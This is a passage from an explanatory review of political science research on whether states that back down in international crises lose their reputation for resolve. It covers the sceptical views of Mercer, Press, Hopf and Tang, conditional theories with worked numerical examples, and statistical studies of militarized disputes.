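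In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia protested, with Russian support. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, whose army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, gave way. The third crisis was again over Morocco. French troops had moved into the interior, and in July 1911 Germany sent the gunboat *Panther* to the port of Agadir and demanded compensation. Britain publicly supported France. In November Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo, much less than it had asked for.

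Germany therefore backed down twice in six years over the same country and against the same opponents. According to Sitaraman's summary, Mercer found that Britain, France and Russia attributed Germany's defeats to its situation. When they did consider its record, they thought its earlier defeats made it more likely to carry out a threat in future. This fits Mercer's claim that a retreat does not produce a reputation for weakness. It fits less well with the idea that leaders ignore the past, since these leaders drew the lesson from it that the "never again" theory predicts.

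Russia's retreat in 1909 points to a difficulty with this view. If German and Austrian leaders attributed the retreat to the condition of the Russian army, as Mercer's theory implies they should, they had no reason to think Russia timid, but they had reason to expect it to give way again until it had rearmed. Explaining a retreat by circumstances prevents a reputation for irresolution from forming, but it can still encourage a challenger to try again before the circumstances change. Russia had rebuilt much of its army by July 1914, and it mobilised when Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia.

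### Where Mercer and Press disagree

Press and Mercer both think that a state can back down without looking weak to its adversaries afterwards, but they disagree about the effect of standing firm. Press expects leaders in a crisis to ignore a record of firmness just as they ignore a record of retreat. Mercer expects adversaries to attribute firmness to character and to predict more of it in other disputes.

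*Revisiting Reputation* derives different predictions from the two theories. Under both, states that recently backed down should be challenged no more often than other states. Mercer's theory implies fewer challenges for states that recently stood firm, while Press's implies no difference. Evidence that firmness deters challenges would therefore count against Press's theory but not Mercer's, and evidence that retreats attract them would count against both.

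Mercer believes that states can have reputations for firmness, but he concludes that reputation is not worth fighting for. The asymmetry in his theory makes these two positions compatible. An adversary that already thinks a state is stubborn will explain away a retreat, so one retreat does little harm. A state also cannot improve its reputation with its allies by fighting, because they will explain away whatever it does for them.

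Mercer later studied what allies thought at the start of the Korean War. Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that Western European governments were in "near-panic" over whether the United States would act. According to Sitaraman, Mercer found otherwise. When the British Cabinet met, Korea was fourth on its agenda, and some ministers could not find the country on a map. The French considered Korea strategically unimportant and worried that the Americans would be too resolute and start a world war over it. In a 2013 article quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013), Mercer wrote that leaders did worry about their reputations, "but their worries were often mistaken". The finding shows that Acheson misjudged his allies, but it does not bear directly on Truman's public argument, which was about would-be aggressors.

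Mercer also has a logical objection to fighting for reputation. Suppose the United States fails to enforce its red line in Syria, and President Bashar al-Assad knows this has hurt American credibility. Assad may reason that President Obama can't risk bluffing twice, so the next threat will be real. But if Obama can predict this reasoning, he might bluff again and expect Assad to believe him, and Assad may foresee that too. Mercer argues that this reasoning has no natural end, so nobody can work out from reputation which policy to choose.

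Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model partly answers Mercer's regress. The rivals in the model know that a weak chain may be fighting only to look strong, and the model still gives a definite result. Mercer's regress shows that clever guessing about a single retreat can lead to any conclusion, but not that reputation is incoherent. Real governments may not calculate as the model's players do, but they may not follow Mercer's chain of reasoning very far either.

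### Hopf on what Moscow learned

Press and Mercer studied states that faced each other directly. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf asked whether American defeats in distant places changed what Soviet leaders expected of the United States in more important regions. The book criticizes a policy that had drawn the United States into several Third World conflicts, more to deter the Soviet Union than to protect any specific American interest there.

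The book covers nine cases. Six are Soviet gains, in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and three are Soviet losses, in Ghana in 1966, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada in 1983. Vietnam is the most important case. American officials had said so often that a defeat there would ruin their credibility that it should have been the retreat most likely to convince Moscow that the United States was irresolute. Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not conclude this from the American defeat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarise the nine cases as showing that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct in peripheral regions about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia.

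The results did not all support the same conclusion. Hopf calls the Middle East "a boon for deterrence", though he also thinks that case shows the theory needs to be broader. He worked largely from Soviet speeches and published articles, which are a less reliable guide to private views than the archives the other sceptics used. A Soviet leader speaking in public had reasons to celebrate an American defeat and other reasons to avoid sounding reckless, so what he said may have differed from what he told his colleagues. Press, who agrees with Hopf's conclusion, discusses the limits of this research in his book.

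### Tang on anarchy

Shiping Tang gives the most general argument against reputation. In a 2005 article, he contends that reputations for resolve cannot form because international politics is anarchic, meaning that there is no government above states to protect them from one another. A state that wrongly believes its adversary will give way may end up at war, and a state that wrongly believes its ally will stand firm may end up alone. Prudent leaders therefore assume that adversaries are resolute and allies are unreliable, whatever either has done before. On this reasoning, a state cannot lose a reputation with its adversaries by backing down, or gain one with its allies by fighting.

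Tang and Mercer predict much the same behaviour towards a retreating adversary, but for different reasons. Mercer attributes it to leaders' biased judgment about character, and Tang to a cautious assumption they make because a mistake would be so dangerous.

The argument seems to imply too much. If governments always assumed that their adversaries would fight, few would take a gamble like the one Argentina took in 1982. By the same reasoning, anarchy should also prevent other kinds of reputation, but *Revisiting Reputation* cites studies that found reputations for honesty between states, and others that found that past conduct affects alliances, sovereign debt and economic sanctions. States are as unprotected in those dealings as in crises, though misjudging a borrower is less dangerous than misjudging an army. A weaker version of Tang's claim, that leaders become more cautious about relying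 on an opponent's record as the danger grows, would be close to Press's explanation.

### Leaders who guard a record that others ignore

In the documents Press studied, the American and British officials who paid so little attention to Khrushchev's record worried constantly about their own. *The Politics of "Credibility"*, a commentary in The American Conservative, quotes the passage from *Calculating Credibility* in which he describes the puzzle that leaders keep their own commitments with great care but do not pay attention to whether their adversaries keep theirs.

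Leaders sometimes act on this worry. In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and President Gerald Ford's administration used force to show resolve after Vietnam. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that Clare and Danilovic found a similar pattern among long-standing rivals, in which states that backed down in one crisis are more likely to start a later dispute.

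The American Conservative suggests two explanations for why leaders worry about looking weak. They may overestimate how aggressive their opponents are by nature, and so expect them to exploit any hesitation. Or they may worry mainly about critics at home, who will accuse them of weakness whatever foreign governments think. In both cases, the fear of losing a reputation abroad is either mistaken or a cover for another concern. Both explanations are plausible, but the commentary offers little evidence for either.

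Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics have no good explanation for why so many leaders believe in reputation, with the partial exception of Tang, who writes of a "cult of reputation". They suspect that leaders believe in it because it does matter. If so, scholars may have misinterpreted leaders' silence about other states' records. Leaders could be judging opponents by their past conduct without mentioning it, and they would then be right to expect opponents to judge them the same way.

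### Past conduct inside estimates of interest

The main reply to Press is that a past retreat can influence leaders who never mention it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that past conduct matters mainly because it changes estimates of an opponent's interests. If so, a leader who has revised such an estimate has no need to mention the retreat that prompted it.

A foreign ministry might watch a rival give up two distant colonies and conclude that the rival cares little about such places. Its officials might then repeat that conclusion in briefings for years without mentioning the history. In a crisis over a third colony, the minister might say that the rival has no real interest in it. A historian who sorts the minister's remarks into "interests" and "past actions" would count this one as evidence for the current calculus theory, even though the belief came from the two earlier retreats.

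Hitler made roughly this kind of inference in his speech of August 1939. He said that Poland had asked Britain for a loan to rearm, and that Britain would not risk eight million pounds there although it had put half a billion into China. He concluded that Britain "does not really want to support Poland". This was a conclusion about Britain's interests, but he based it on something Britain had done. Press could fairly answer that the loan was part of the dispute then under way and had nothing to do with backing down at Munich. The example shows only how easily a leader can mix judgments about past conduct with judgments about present interests.

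Press accepts that this indirect use of an opponent's record would be evidence that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that he searched much less hard for it than for leaders who predict an opponent's behaviour by citing an earlier crisis. A better test would track leaders' estimates over time. If Western leaders learned from Khrushchev's first lapsed deadline, their estimate of how much he cared about Berlin should have fallen between 1958 and 1961, whether or not anyone mentioned the deadline.

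The second part of the reply is that, as in the Falklands case, an opponent's record may influence the decision to start a dispute and then go unmentioned once the crisis has begun. James Fearon made this point most prominently, and it means that historians who read only the minutes of crisis meetings will tend to miss the effect.

This objection is stronger against Press's Cuban case than against his Berlin case. The Cuban crisis lasted less than two weeks after Kennedy learned of the missiles, while the dispute over Berlin lasted for years, with quiet months in which Western governments could reconsider their view of the Soviets. If the lapsed deadlines had seriously lowered their opinion of Soviet resolve, some trace of it ought to appear in the papers from those months. The objection also makes the reputation theory hard to disprove from archives. If any statement about interests may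 contain a forgotten lesson about the past, then a lack of references to past behavior can't count against the theory. Its defenders need other evidence, such as counts of which states face new disputes, or experiments that vary a state's record while holding its power and stakes constant.

Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, repeat Mitton's complaint that Press, Mercer and Hopf tested too crude a theory. In their own version, resolve is one of four requirements for a credible threat. The defender must also say clearly what it will not accept, show that it is committed to the interest at stake, and have the means to act. It can demonstrate resolve in the present crisis or in similar earlier ones. They also object to how commentators in 2013 turned the sceptics' findings about European great powers and two nuclear rivals into confident advice about a superpower's threat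 to a much smaller state. But they agree with the sceptics that fighting solely to maintain a reputation is foolish, and credit them with reminding policy-makers of it.

The sceptics have continued to find support in crisis outcomes. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain examined American crises since the Second World War and concluded that the success of American threats did not depend on whether the United States had followed through on earlier ones. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo praise the analysis as careful but think its conclusion is wrong, because reputation affects far more than the outcomes of confrontations. A state with a poor record may have to enter more confrontations, even if it wins them all.

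## The view that reputation matters only under certain conditions

A third group of scholars thinks a retreat damages a state's reputation only in some circumstances, and tries to establish which. The political scientist Don Casler described this middle position in Duck of Minerva. In his view, research on reputation supports neither the "doomsayers" nor people who say there is "nothing to see here".

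This view helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Sartori's working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) cites Paul Huth's 1997 argument that past behaviour is most likely to matter when a new dispute involves the same adversary or the same region. Sartori's own explanation is that part of a state's resolve lasts and part changes. Hidden military strengths and attitudes to a whole class of issues tend to last, while public support for war can change quickly. An observer who sees a retreat learns about both parts together, but only the lasting part helps predict what the state will do next.

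### The conditions and the reasons for them

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that a leader who relies on an opponent's reputation is comparing the present dispute to a past one, so the opponent's record is a better guide when the two disputes are more alike. Disputes in the same region tend to be alike because they involve similar interests and require a state to send its forces a similar distance. But a leader can also draw on a dispute from far away if it involved the same issue. Argentina's foreign minister, for example, considered Suez and Rhodesia when judging Britain's resolve over the Falklands.

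Two disputes with the same adversary usually have even more in common. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that after a country backs down, others become more likely to challenge it, especially the opponent who benefited.

It also matters whether the challenger expects to face the defender again. Sartori argues that a challenger that does can use what it learns about the defender's resolve to choose its later demands, so it has more reason to start a crisis to find out, despite the losses it may suffer. A challenger that will never return would suffer those losses for information that only others could use. As in the chain-store models, a reputation is also worth more to a defender that will use it often. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that losses as heavy as those in Korea were easier to justify when the United States was certain to confront the Soviet Union repeatedly. By 2016, they thought, the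 United States had no comparable adversary, and losses on that scale would have been excessive.

Tingley and Walter's *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* tested the defender's side of this argument in a laboratory. Subjects played a version of the chain-store game for real rewards, with different numbers of potential entrants. They generally built reputations and profited from them, but some did not respond to the incentives as the model predicted.

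A recent retreat should count for more than an old one because less has changed since, and a change of leader may matter most. *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023) discusses a book by Danielle Lupton, who argues that individual leaders have reputations, as states do. Observers know least about a leader who has just taken office, so Lupton expects the leader's first statements and actions to affect that reputation most. Debs agrees that information about a country's resolve should be more useful while the same leader is in power.

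There is also evidence that a country's record outlasts its leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that the effects of past conduct persist after a new leader takes over. In survey experiments, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth find that countries have large reputations of their own. They suggest that a reputation attaches most strongly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. If they are right, a new leader should make a bigger difference in a personal dictatorship than in a state where many people share decisions about war.

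The German case fits this view poorly. Between 1936 and 1939 Germany repeatedly faced Britain and France, on the same continent and over similar issues, and Neville Chamberlain was Britain's prime minister both at Munich and when Germany invaded Poland. Nearly all the conditions were present, yet Press found that German leaders almost never mentioned the Allies' record. Sartori acknowledges that this is an exception to the pattern.

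### When disputes are too much alike

Surprisingly, Sartori's model also implies that reputations become harder to form when disputes are extremely similar. An irresolute state that accepts a poor offer reveals that it is irresolute, and the next challenger will offer it less, so it wants compensation now. Suppose that revealing its weakness would lower its payoff in the next dispute by 40, but only if it is still irresolute by then. It needs an extra 28 now if the chance of that is 70 percent, and an extra 36 if the chance is 90 percent.

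At some point this becomes more than the challenger is willing to concede. If the challenger instead makes an offer so generous that even a resolute state would accept it, nobody learns whether the defender is resolute. Reputations therefore form most easily when much, but not all, of a state's resolve carries over to the next dispute.

The same difficulty arises when both sides expect a much larger dispute to follow, because a reputation is then so valuable that an irresolute state would demand too much to give it up. Sartori concludes that if American leaders fought in Korea with future crises in Europe in mind, they were unlikely to gain a reputation for resolve by doing so. An existing reputation is more likely to help in a large dispute that nobody expected, perhaps like the one with Russia over Ukraine in 2014. Sartori deduces this from a model with only two disputes and does not show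 that Soviet leaders discounted the American effort in Korea for this reason.

### Crescenzi on learning from other states' experience

Mark Crescenzi offers a way to measure similarity. Crescenzi (2007), in *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, models how a government learns about an opponent by watching how that opponent treats other countries. Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007), in *Reputation, History, and War*, illustrate this with North Korea, which can learn about the United States from American conduct towards Iraq. Iraq is a useful stand-in because it resembles North Korea in power and policy. China and Canada are much less useful, China because it is far more powerful than North Korea and Canada because its policies are so different.

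To score the reputation of state B in the eyes of state A, the model considers every other state C and calculates

*R* = Σ(*h* × *s* × *m*) / (*N* − 2).

Here *h* is the history between B and C, from −1 for extreme hostility to 1 for extreme cooperation. The similarity between A's and C's foreign policies is *s*, also from −1 to 1, and *m* is the similarity of their power, from 0 to 1. *N* is the number of states in the world. The history fades towards zero when nothing happens between B and C, and fades more slowly if they have had many dealings.

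Suppose that *h* is −0.8 for the United States and Iraq, and that Iraq's similarity to North Korea is 0.7 in policy and 0.9 in power. Iraq then contributes about −0.50 to the sum. A country with an equally hostile history with the United States and the same similarity in power, but a policy similarity of only 0.1, would contribute about −0.07. If *s* is negative, the sign of the contribution reverses, so American hostility towards a state whose policies are opposed to North Korea's would improve the American score.

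Crescenzi and colleagues applied the model to pairs of states from 1817 to 2000, counting a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. War was more likely between two states if one of them had a hostile history with states similar to the other. This held after they controlled for the pair's own history, shared borders, major-power status and type of government.

The result supports the idea that governments learn from other states' disputes, and learn more when those states resemble them. But it concerns a reputation for hostility, not for resolve, and it contradicts the advice that Schelling's followers might draw from it. Crescenzi and his co-authors argue that a violent record makes war more likely because the other side stops believing that a peaceful settlement would last. Hardliners gain influence, and the public comes to see compromise as weakness. In *Of friends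 and foes*, Crescenzi (2018) also concludes that reputations for conflict make crises worse.

The correlation may have another explanation. States with similar foreign policies are often allies, so a country that quarrels with one may end up fighting another over the same issue, even if no one considered reputation.

### How much of the lesson has to carry over

The earlier numerical example shows why similarity can decide whether a challenge happens. One retreat lowered the chance of firmness from 0.55 to 0.28, below the one-third threshold for an ordinary challenger. Now suppose the new dispute is different enough that only half the lesson carries over. The chance of firmness becomes

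0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41,

which is above one third, so no challenge follows. The table adds a bolder challenger that loses only 1, not 2, if the defender stands firm.

| Share of the lesson that carries over | Chance the defender stands firm | Ordinary challenger's average gain | Bolder challenger's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | +0.17 | +0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.35 | −0.04 | +0.31 |
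| Half | 0.41 | −0.24 | +0.17 |
| None | 0.55 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

The ordinary challenger acts only if about 80 percent of the lesson carries over. Several small differences between disputes can together bring the share below that level. If a change of leader preserves 90 percent of the lesson and a change of region preserves 85 percent of what remains, about 77 percent carries over.

Repeated retreats would not change this challenger's mind if only half the lesson carried over. Even if observers became certain that the defender was irresolute in the old kind of dispute, they would put the chance of firmness in the new kind at 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.38. The bolder challenger would stay out if there had been no retreat but act after one, even with only half the lesson. A partial lesson therefore matters most to states that were already close to making a challenge. Nobody has measured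 how much carries over in real disputes, so we can't tell from this example how common such cases are.

### Which reputation, and in whose eyes

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler review recent books on the subject. They think the books take an important step towards agreement that reputation matters in world politics, and clarify when observers are most likely to rely on it. But they think scholars have paid too much attention to the situation and too little to the observer's psychology. They also object that scholars have focused almost entirely on reputations for resolve.

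A state can improve one reputation while damaging another. Yarhi-Milo's essay *The Credibility Trap*, in Foreign Affairs (2024), cites Van Jackson's research on North Korea, whose frequent threats against the United States helped it look resolute, but whose failure to carry them out also made it look inconsistent and dishonest. Similarly, the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 may have suggested a lack of resolve, but it could also have shown that President Biden kept his word, since he had promised to withdraw.

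Some of the disagreement between Pfundstein Chamberlain and her critics comes from the same ambiguity. She replied in War on the Rocks that she had tested only a "take-action reputation", meaning a reputation for carrying out threats. She found that the United States had carried out all its compellent threats in crises between 1945 and 2007, so its record cannot show how much harm failing to carry one out would have done.

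It also does not show that opponents thought the United States would accept heavy losses. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote Saddam Hussein's remark that the Americans had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed". He could have expected the United States to use force against him in 2003 and still doubted that it would fight its way into Baghdad.

Yarhi-Milo's essay is mainly about how observers interpret what leaders do. She accepts that, all else being equal, a reputation for resolve changes how adversaries behave, but she thinks leaders have little control over their reputation because adversaries read the same act in different ways. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, and the United States did not retaliate. Secretary of State William Rogers said that the powerful must be more restrained than the weak. An observer who thought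 he meant it might have seen the restraint as a sign of American strength, while one who thought he was making excuses would have ignored the statement.

Observers may also learn from events unrelated to foreign disputes. Yarhi-Milo writes that Soviet leaders thought President Reagan more resolute after he fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said he was impressed that Kennedy had overruled his own military leaders during the Cuban crisis. Both episodes fit Lupton's focus on individual leaders, but a measure of similarity between disputes, such as Crescenzi's, would miss them. Yarhi-Milo warns that leaders' statements about how they judged the United States may be performative, and this warning applies to Khrushchev's memoirs too.

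The trap in her title is that Americans who blame the world's disorder on lost credibility will expect more challenges and turn to more hawkish policies. Costly attempts to show resolve could then provoke the crises they were meant to prevent, much as in Jervis's spiral model. She concludes that the past matters, but less than the credibility of the signals a government is sending now. Her practical advice is therefore close to Press's, though her research with Weisiger is among the main evidence against him.

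### Schwartz on war-weariness

Joshua Schwartz thinks both the traditional view and the sceptical one overlook how fighting changes a state. In his doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), he argues that a war can leave a country less willing to fight the next one, and that foreign governments notice the signs and lower their opinion of its resolve. The chain-store models do not allow a country's actual resolve to change in this way.

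Schwartz ran survey experiments on members of the public and of the British Parliament. He also did statistical analyses of party manifestos and militarised disputes, and historical case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. He found that backing down hurts a state's reputation for resolve, all else being equal. But he also found that fighting can reduce a state's later resolve, and that visible war-weariness can damage its reputation at least as much as standing firm improves it.

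In the numerical example, one firm response raised observers' estimate of the chance that the defender would stand firm next time from 0.55 to 0.77. Suppose that a country weary from fighting stands firm in only 20 percent of disputes. If observers think there is a 39 percent chance that the fighting has left the defender weary, their estimate falls back to 0.55. If they think the chance is 86 percent, their estimate falls to 0.28, no higher than if the defender had retreated.

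The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), an article about research the foundation supported, lists the circumstances in which Schwartz expects weariness: a war for regime change, few direct security interests, high human and financial costs, and defeat. A war fought mainly for reputation is likely to involve few direct security interests, because a state with strong ones would have other reasons to fight. Vietnam fits the description well. Yarhi-Milo also notes that the war, fought partly to show resolve, made later presidents wary of distant interventions.

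The article appeared in the first weeks of the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. It quotes Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, who thought the war would greatly strengthen American deterrence. Trump had promised to back Iranian protesters and then done nothing, and she believed he was thinking about this. Schwartz's theory suggests the opposite, because polls already showed relatively strong opposition to the war among Americans. But the article offers no evidence of what Russian or Chinese leaders had concluded from the war.

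## Whether states that yield are challenged more often

If backing down damages a state's reputation, states that have recently backed down should face more new disputes than other states. Press's and Mercer's theories both imply that they should not. A government that considers a challenge and decides against it may leave no record in the archives, so political scientists have counted disputes instead. *Revisiting Reputation*, by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, provides the most directly relevant count.

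### How they identified states with a bad reputation

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo started from a standard data set of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other.

They treated each pair of states as two cases, so a French challenge to Germany counted separately from a German challenge to France. A state that has backed down may pick a fight to restore its image. If they had recorded only whether the pair was in a dispute, challenges made by that state would have looked like challenges against it.

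Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also needed a rule for deciding which states had a bad reputation, and they used only the two outcomes they thought were unambiguous. In their data, a state acquires a bad reputation when it yields without using force, and a good one when it uses force and wins. Stalemates, compromises and defeats in battle count as neither, because observers could interpret them as either strength or weakness. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for example, but it showed considerable resolve by fighting at all from a weak position.

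Both reputations fade over ten years. A state that yields in 1990 scores 1 in 1991, 0.9 in 1992 and so on, until the score reaches zero in 2001.

The statistical model estimates how the chance of a new challenge changes with this score, other things being equal. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for the two states' relative and combined capabilities, whether they were allies, how democratic the less democratic one was, and whether either was a major power. They also controlled for whether the two shared a land border or had no more than 150 miles of water between them.

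The most important control is the number of disputes the target had been in during the previous ten years. A state that is often in disputes has more opportunities to yield and also attracts more challenges, so yielding and being challenged would be correlated even if other states ignored its record.

### The results

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that, before controlling for this activity, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. With the control, it was still more than twice as likely, so differences in activity account for less than half of the original gap.

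| Comparison | Difference in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no retreat in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for the target's past activity | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers that had no part in the retreat | About 60 percent higher |
| No victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 percent higher |
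| Yielded over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |

A retreat has a slightly larger effect on the chance of a challenge than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair with one full autocracy. This comparison is demanding because the peace between democracies is one of the best-known regularities in international relations.

The result also held up when they changed the method. They tried a separate data set on international crises, and they repeated the analysis using only targets that had been in at least one dispute in the previous ten years. They also tried a different score, which sets a state's retreats against its victories:

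score = Σ*w*(*B* − *F*) / Σ*w*(*B* + *F* + *O*).

Here *B* is the number of disputes in a given year in which the state backed down, *F* the number it won by force and *O* the number that ended in some other way. The weight *w* is 0.9 for last year and falls by 0.1 for each earlier year. A state whose only recent dispute was a retreat scores 1. If it had also been in three stalemates in the same year, it would score 0.25, because the retreat would be one of its four disputes. This version gave similar results.

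The finding about victors is more fragile, because the benefit of a recent victory almost disappears without the control for past activity. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reasonably argue that states that win by force tend to be in many disputes, which hides the benefit. But the result then depends on how well a simple count of past disputes measures a state's exposure to new ones. If the result is right, it counts against Press's theory but not Mercer's, while the main finding about retreats counts against both.

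Excluding the state that benefited from the retreat tests whether only the winner of a dispute challenges again. With that state excluded, the increase in risk fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. A winner might challenge again because it wants the rest of what it asked for, or because its gains have made it stronger, and neither reason requires a judgment about reputation. Those explanations don't work as well for states that had no part in the dispute, although some of those states may have been friends of the winner with their own grievances.

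The most dramatic result was for territory. States that had yielded over territory were over fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while retreats on other issues had no clear effect on territorial challenges. The estimated effect of those other retreats was positive but small, with a *p*-value of 0.067. If they had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 7 percent of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard, so a small effect remains possible. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of retreat was statistically significant. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found much the same for disputes over a country's regime, but not for disputes over policy, a category that covers many different issues.

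The factor of fifteen probably overstates how much governments infer from a territorial retreat. A state with one unsettled border often has others, which may be why it both yields over territory and faces new territorial claims. The control for past activity doesn't fully solve this problem, because it counts disputes of every kind, not just territorial ones.

Finally, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistically significant difference in the risk after a retreat whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in office. Danielle Lupton's 2018 article *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve*, summarised in Women Also Know Stuff's *Danielle Lupton, Ph.D*, suggests that leaders matter more. Lupton measured how long it took for the same challenger to start another dispute, and found that it took longer when the leader had responded more violently or severely to the last one. The effect for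 states was less consistent, and the results depended on how Lupton measured resolve. The two studies also differ in what they compared, since Lupton looked at stronger and weaker responses while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo singled out states that gave in.

### How much danger a doubling adds

A doubled risk can still be small. Crescenzi and colleagues' study of war uses 634,374 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1817 and 2000. Dividing these by the 2,332 disputes gives about one dispute for every 270 observations, or one for every 540 if we count only challenges by one particular state against the other. That is a risk of about 0.18 percent a year, which would double to 0.37 percent. The true average is somewhat higher, because one dispute can involve several pairs. War is much rarer and began in only 275 of the observations.

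Most of these pairs are distant states with nothing to fight about, while the danger is concentrated among neighbours and rivals. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's doubling of risk applies to an otherwise typical pair. Their probit model adds a fixed amount to an underlying score for a retreat and converts the total into a probability using the normal curve, so a retreat multiplies a low risk by more than a high one. The table assumes that a retreat adds 0.21 to the score, enough to double a risk of 0.1 percent.

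| Yearly risk before the retreat | Yearly risk after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 7.6% | 1.5 |

For the most dangerous pair of states, the annual risk rises by only half, but that adds 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1. A government that has just backed down should worry mainly about the opponents that already concerned it.

Small risks also add up, because a state has many possible challengers. If there are 100 of them and each has a 0.18 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, the state can expect one about every five and a half years. If a retreat raised each of those risks by 60 percent, the state could expect one about every three and a half years, until the effect began to fade.

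### Earlier studies

Before Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, most statistical work looked at crises that were already under way. Paul Huth's influential 1988 study covered 58 cases in which one state threatened another and a third, the defender, tried to protect the target with a threat of its own. Huth found that this threat was more likely to fail if the defender had previously backed down against the same attacker, but also if it had been intransigent. The defender's past behaviour towards other states made no difference.

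This does not support a simple rule that firmness works. Huth suggested that a state bullied into a retreat may be determined not to let it happen again. The defender's best policy in the crisis at hand was to match the attacker's military moves while staying flexible in negotiations.

*The Escalation of Great Power Militarized Disputes* (Huth, Gelpi and Bennett 1993) extended this kind of analysis to 97 confrontations between great powers from 1816 to 1984. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that the studies by Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that conciliatory states did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. They consider these fairly easy cases for the reputation theory, because the opponents, and often the issues, stayed the same.

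Joseph Grieco studied conflicts from 1918 to 1994 and found that states that had failed to use force in an earlier crisis were more likely to face another challenge from the same opponent. But states that had been defeated were less likely to face one. The winner may be satisfied with what it has won, at least for a time. If so, the effect of losing depends on whether the winner still wants something, as well as on what it thinks of the loser.

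For *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), Vesna Danilovic compiled new data for 1895 to 1985 and counted compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. She found that a defender's interests in a dispute were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could protect another state. This favours Press's view, but it is harder to interpret if opponents infer a state's interests partly from its past conduct.

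Crescenzi found that a reputation for hostility affects the likelihood of conflict. The study that found a higher risk of war for states with a hostile record did not distinguish between the state that started a conflict and its target, so its result does not necessarily contradict the finding that victors attract fewer challenges. An aggressive state could deter challengers and still end up in more wars because it starts them.

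### Selection effects

James Fearon raised two objections to Huth's findings. One, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994), concerns the comparison Huth made. Fearon points out that Huth sorted defenders by whether, in their last crisis with the same challenger, they had bullied it, given in to it or reached a stalemate. Huth then compared each group with defenders that had never had a crisis with that challenger. All three groups did worse than the defenders with no earlier crisis, though the result for stalemates was not statistically significant.

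To learn whether the defender's behaviour mattered, Huth needed to compare the three groups with one another. When Fearon did this, he found about a one-in-three chance of seeing differences that large even if behaviour had no effect. What did seem to matter was whether there had been an earlier crisis at all. Fearon reports that the defender's threat failed in 2 of the 18 cases without one and in 18 of the 40 cases with one. (These add up to 20 failures, but his later article implies 24, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

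The same criticism applies to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's simplest comparison, because many states that have not yielded in ten years have not been in a dispute either. Their analysis of states with at least one recent dispute largely addresses this problem, as does their alternative score, which puts retreats and victories at opposite ends of one scale.

Fearon's other objection is that states choose which disputes to enter. A government that expects a defender to fight will start a crisis only if it is very determined, so threats by firm defenders may often fail. Fearon (2002) calls this result paradoxical in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*.

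Suppose there are 100 possible challengers, ranked by how badly they want something. Only the 20 most determined will challenge a defender that looks firm, but the 80 most determined will challenge one that looks weak. Once a crisis begins, a serious warning from either defender turns back everyone except the 10 most determined.

| | Challengers | Challengers that ignore the warning | Failure rate of warnings |
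|---|---|---|---|
| Defender that looks firm | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Defender that looks weak | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

In this example, the defender that looks weak faces four times as many challenges as the one that looks resolute. A good reputation helps only by preventing crises, so a researcher who studied only the crises that occurred would miss this benefit and conclude that looking weak makes a state's warnings more effective.

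Fearon found signs of this in Huth's cases. If something indicates that a defender will fight, only determined opponents will challenge that defender, so the same indicator should also predict that the defender's threats will fail. The table gives correlations for four kinds of tie between the defender and the state it was protecting.

| Tie | Correlation with the defender's decision to fight | Correlation with the success of its threat |
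|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographic closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

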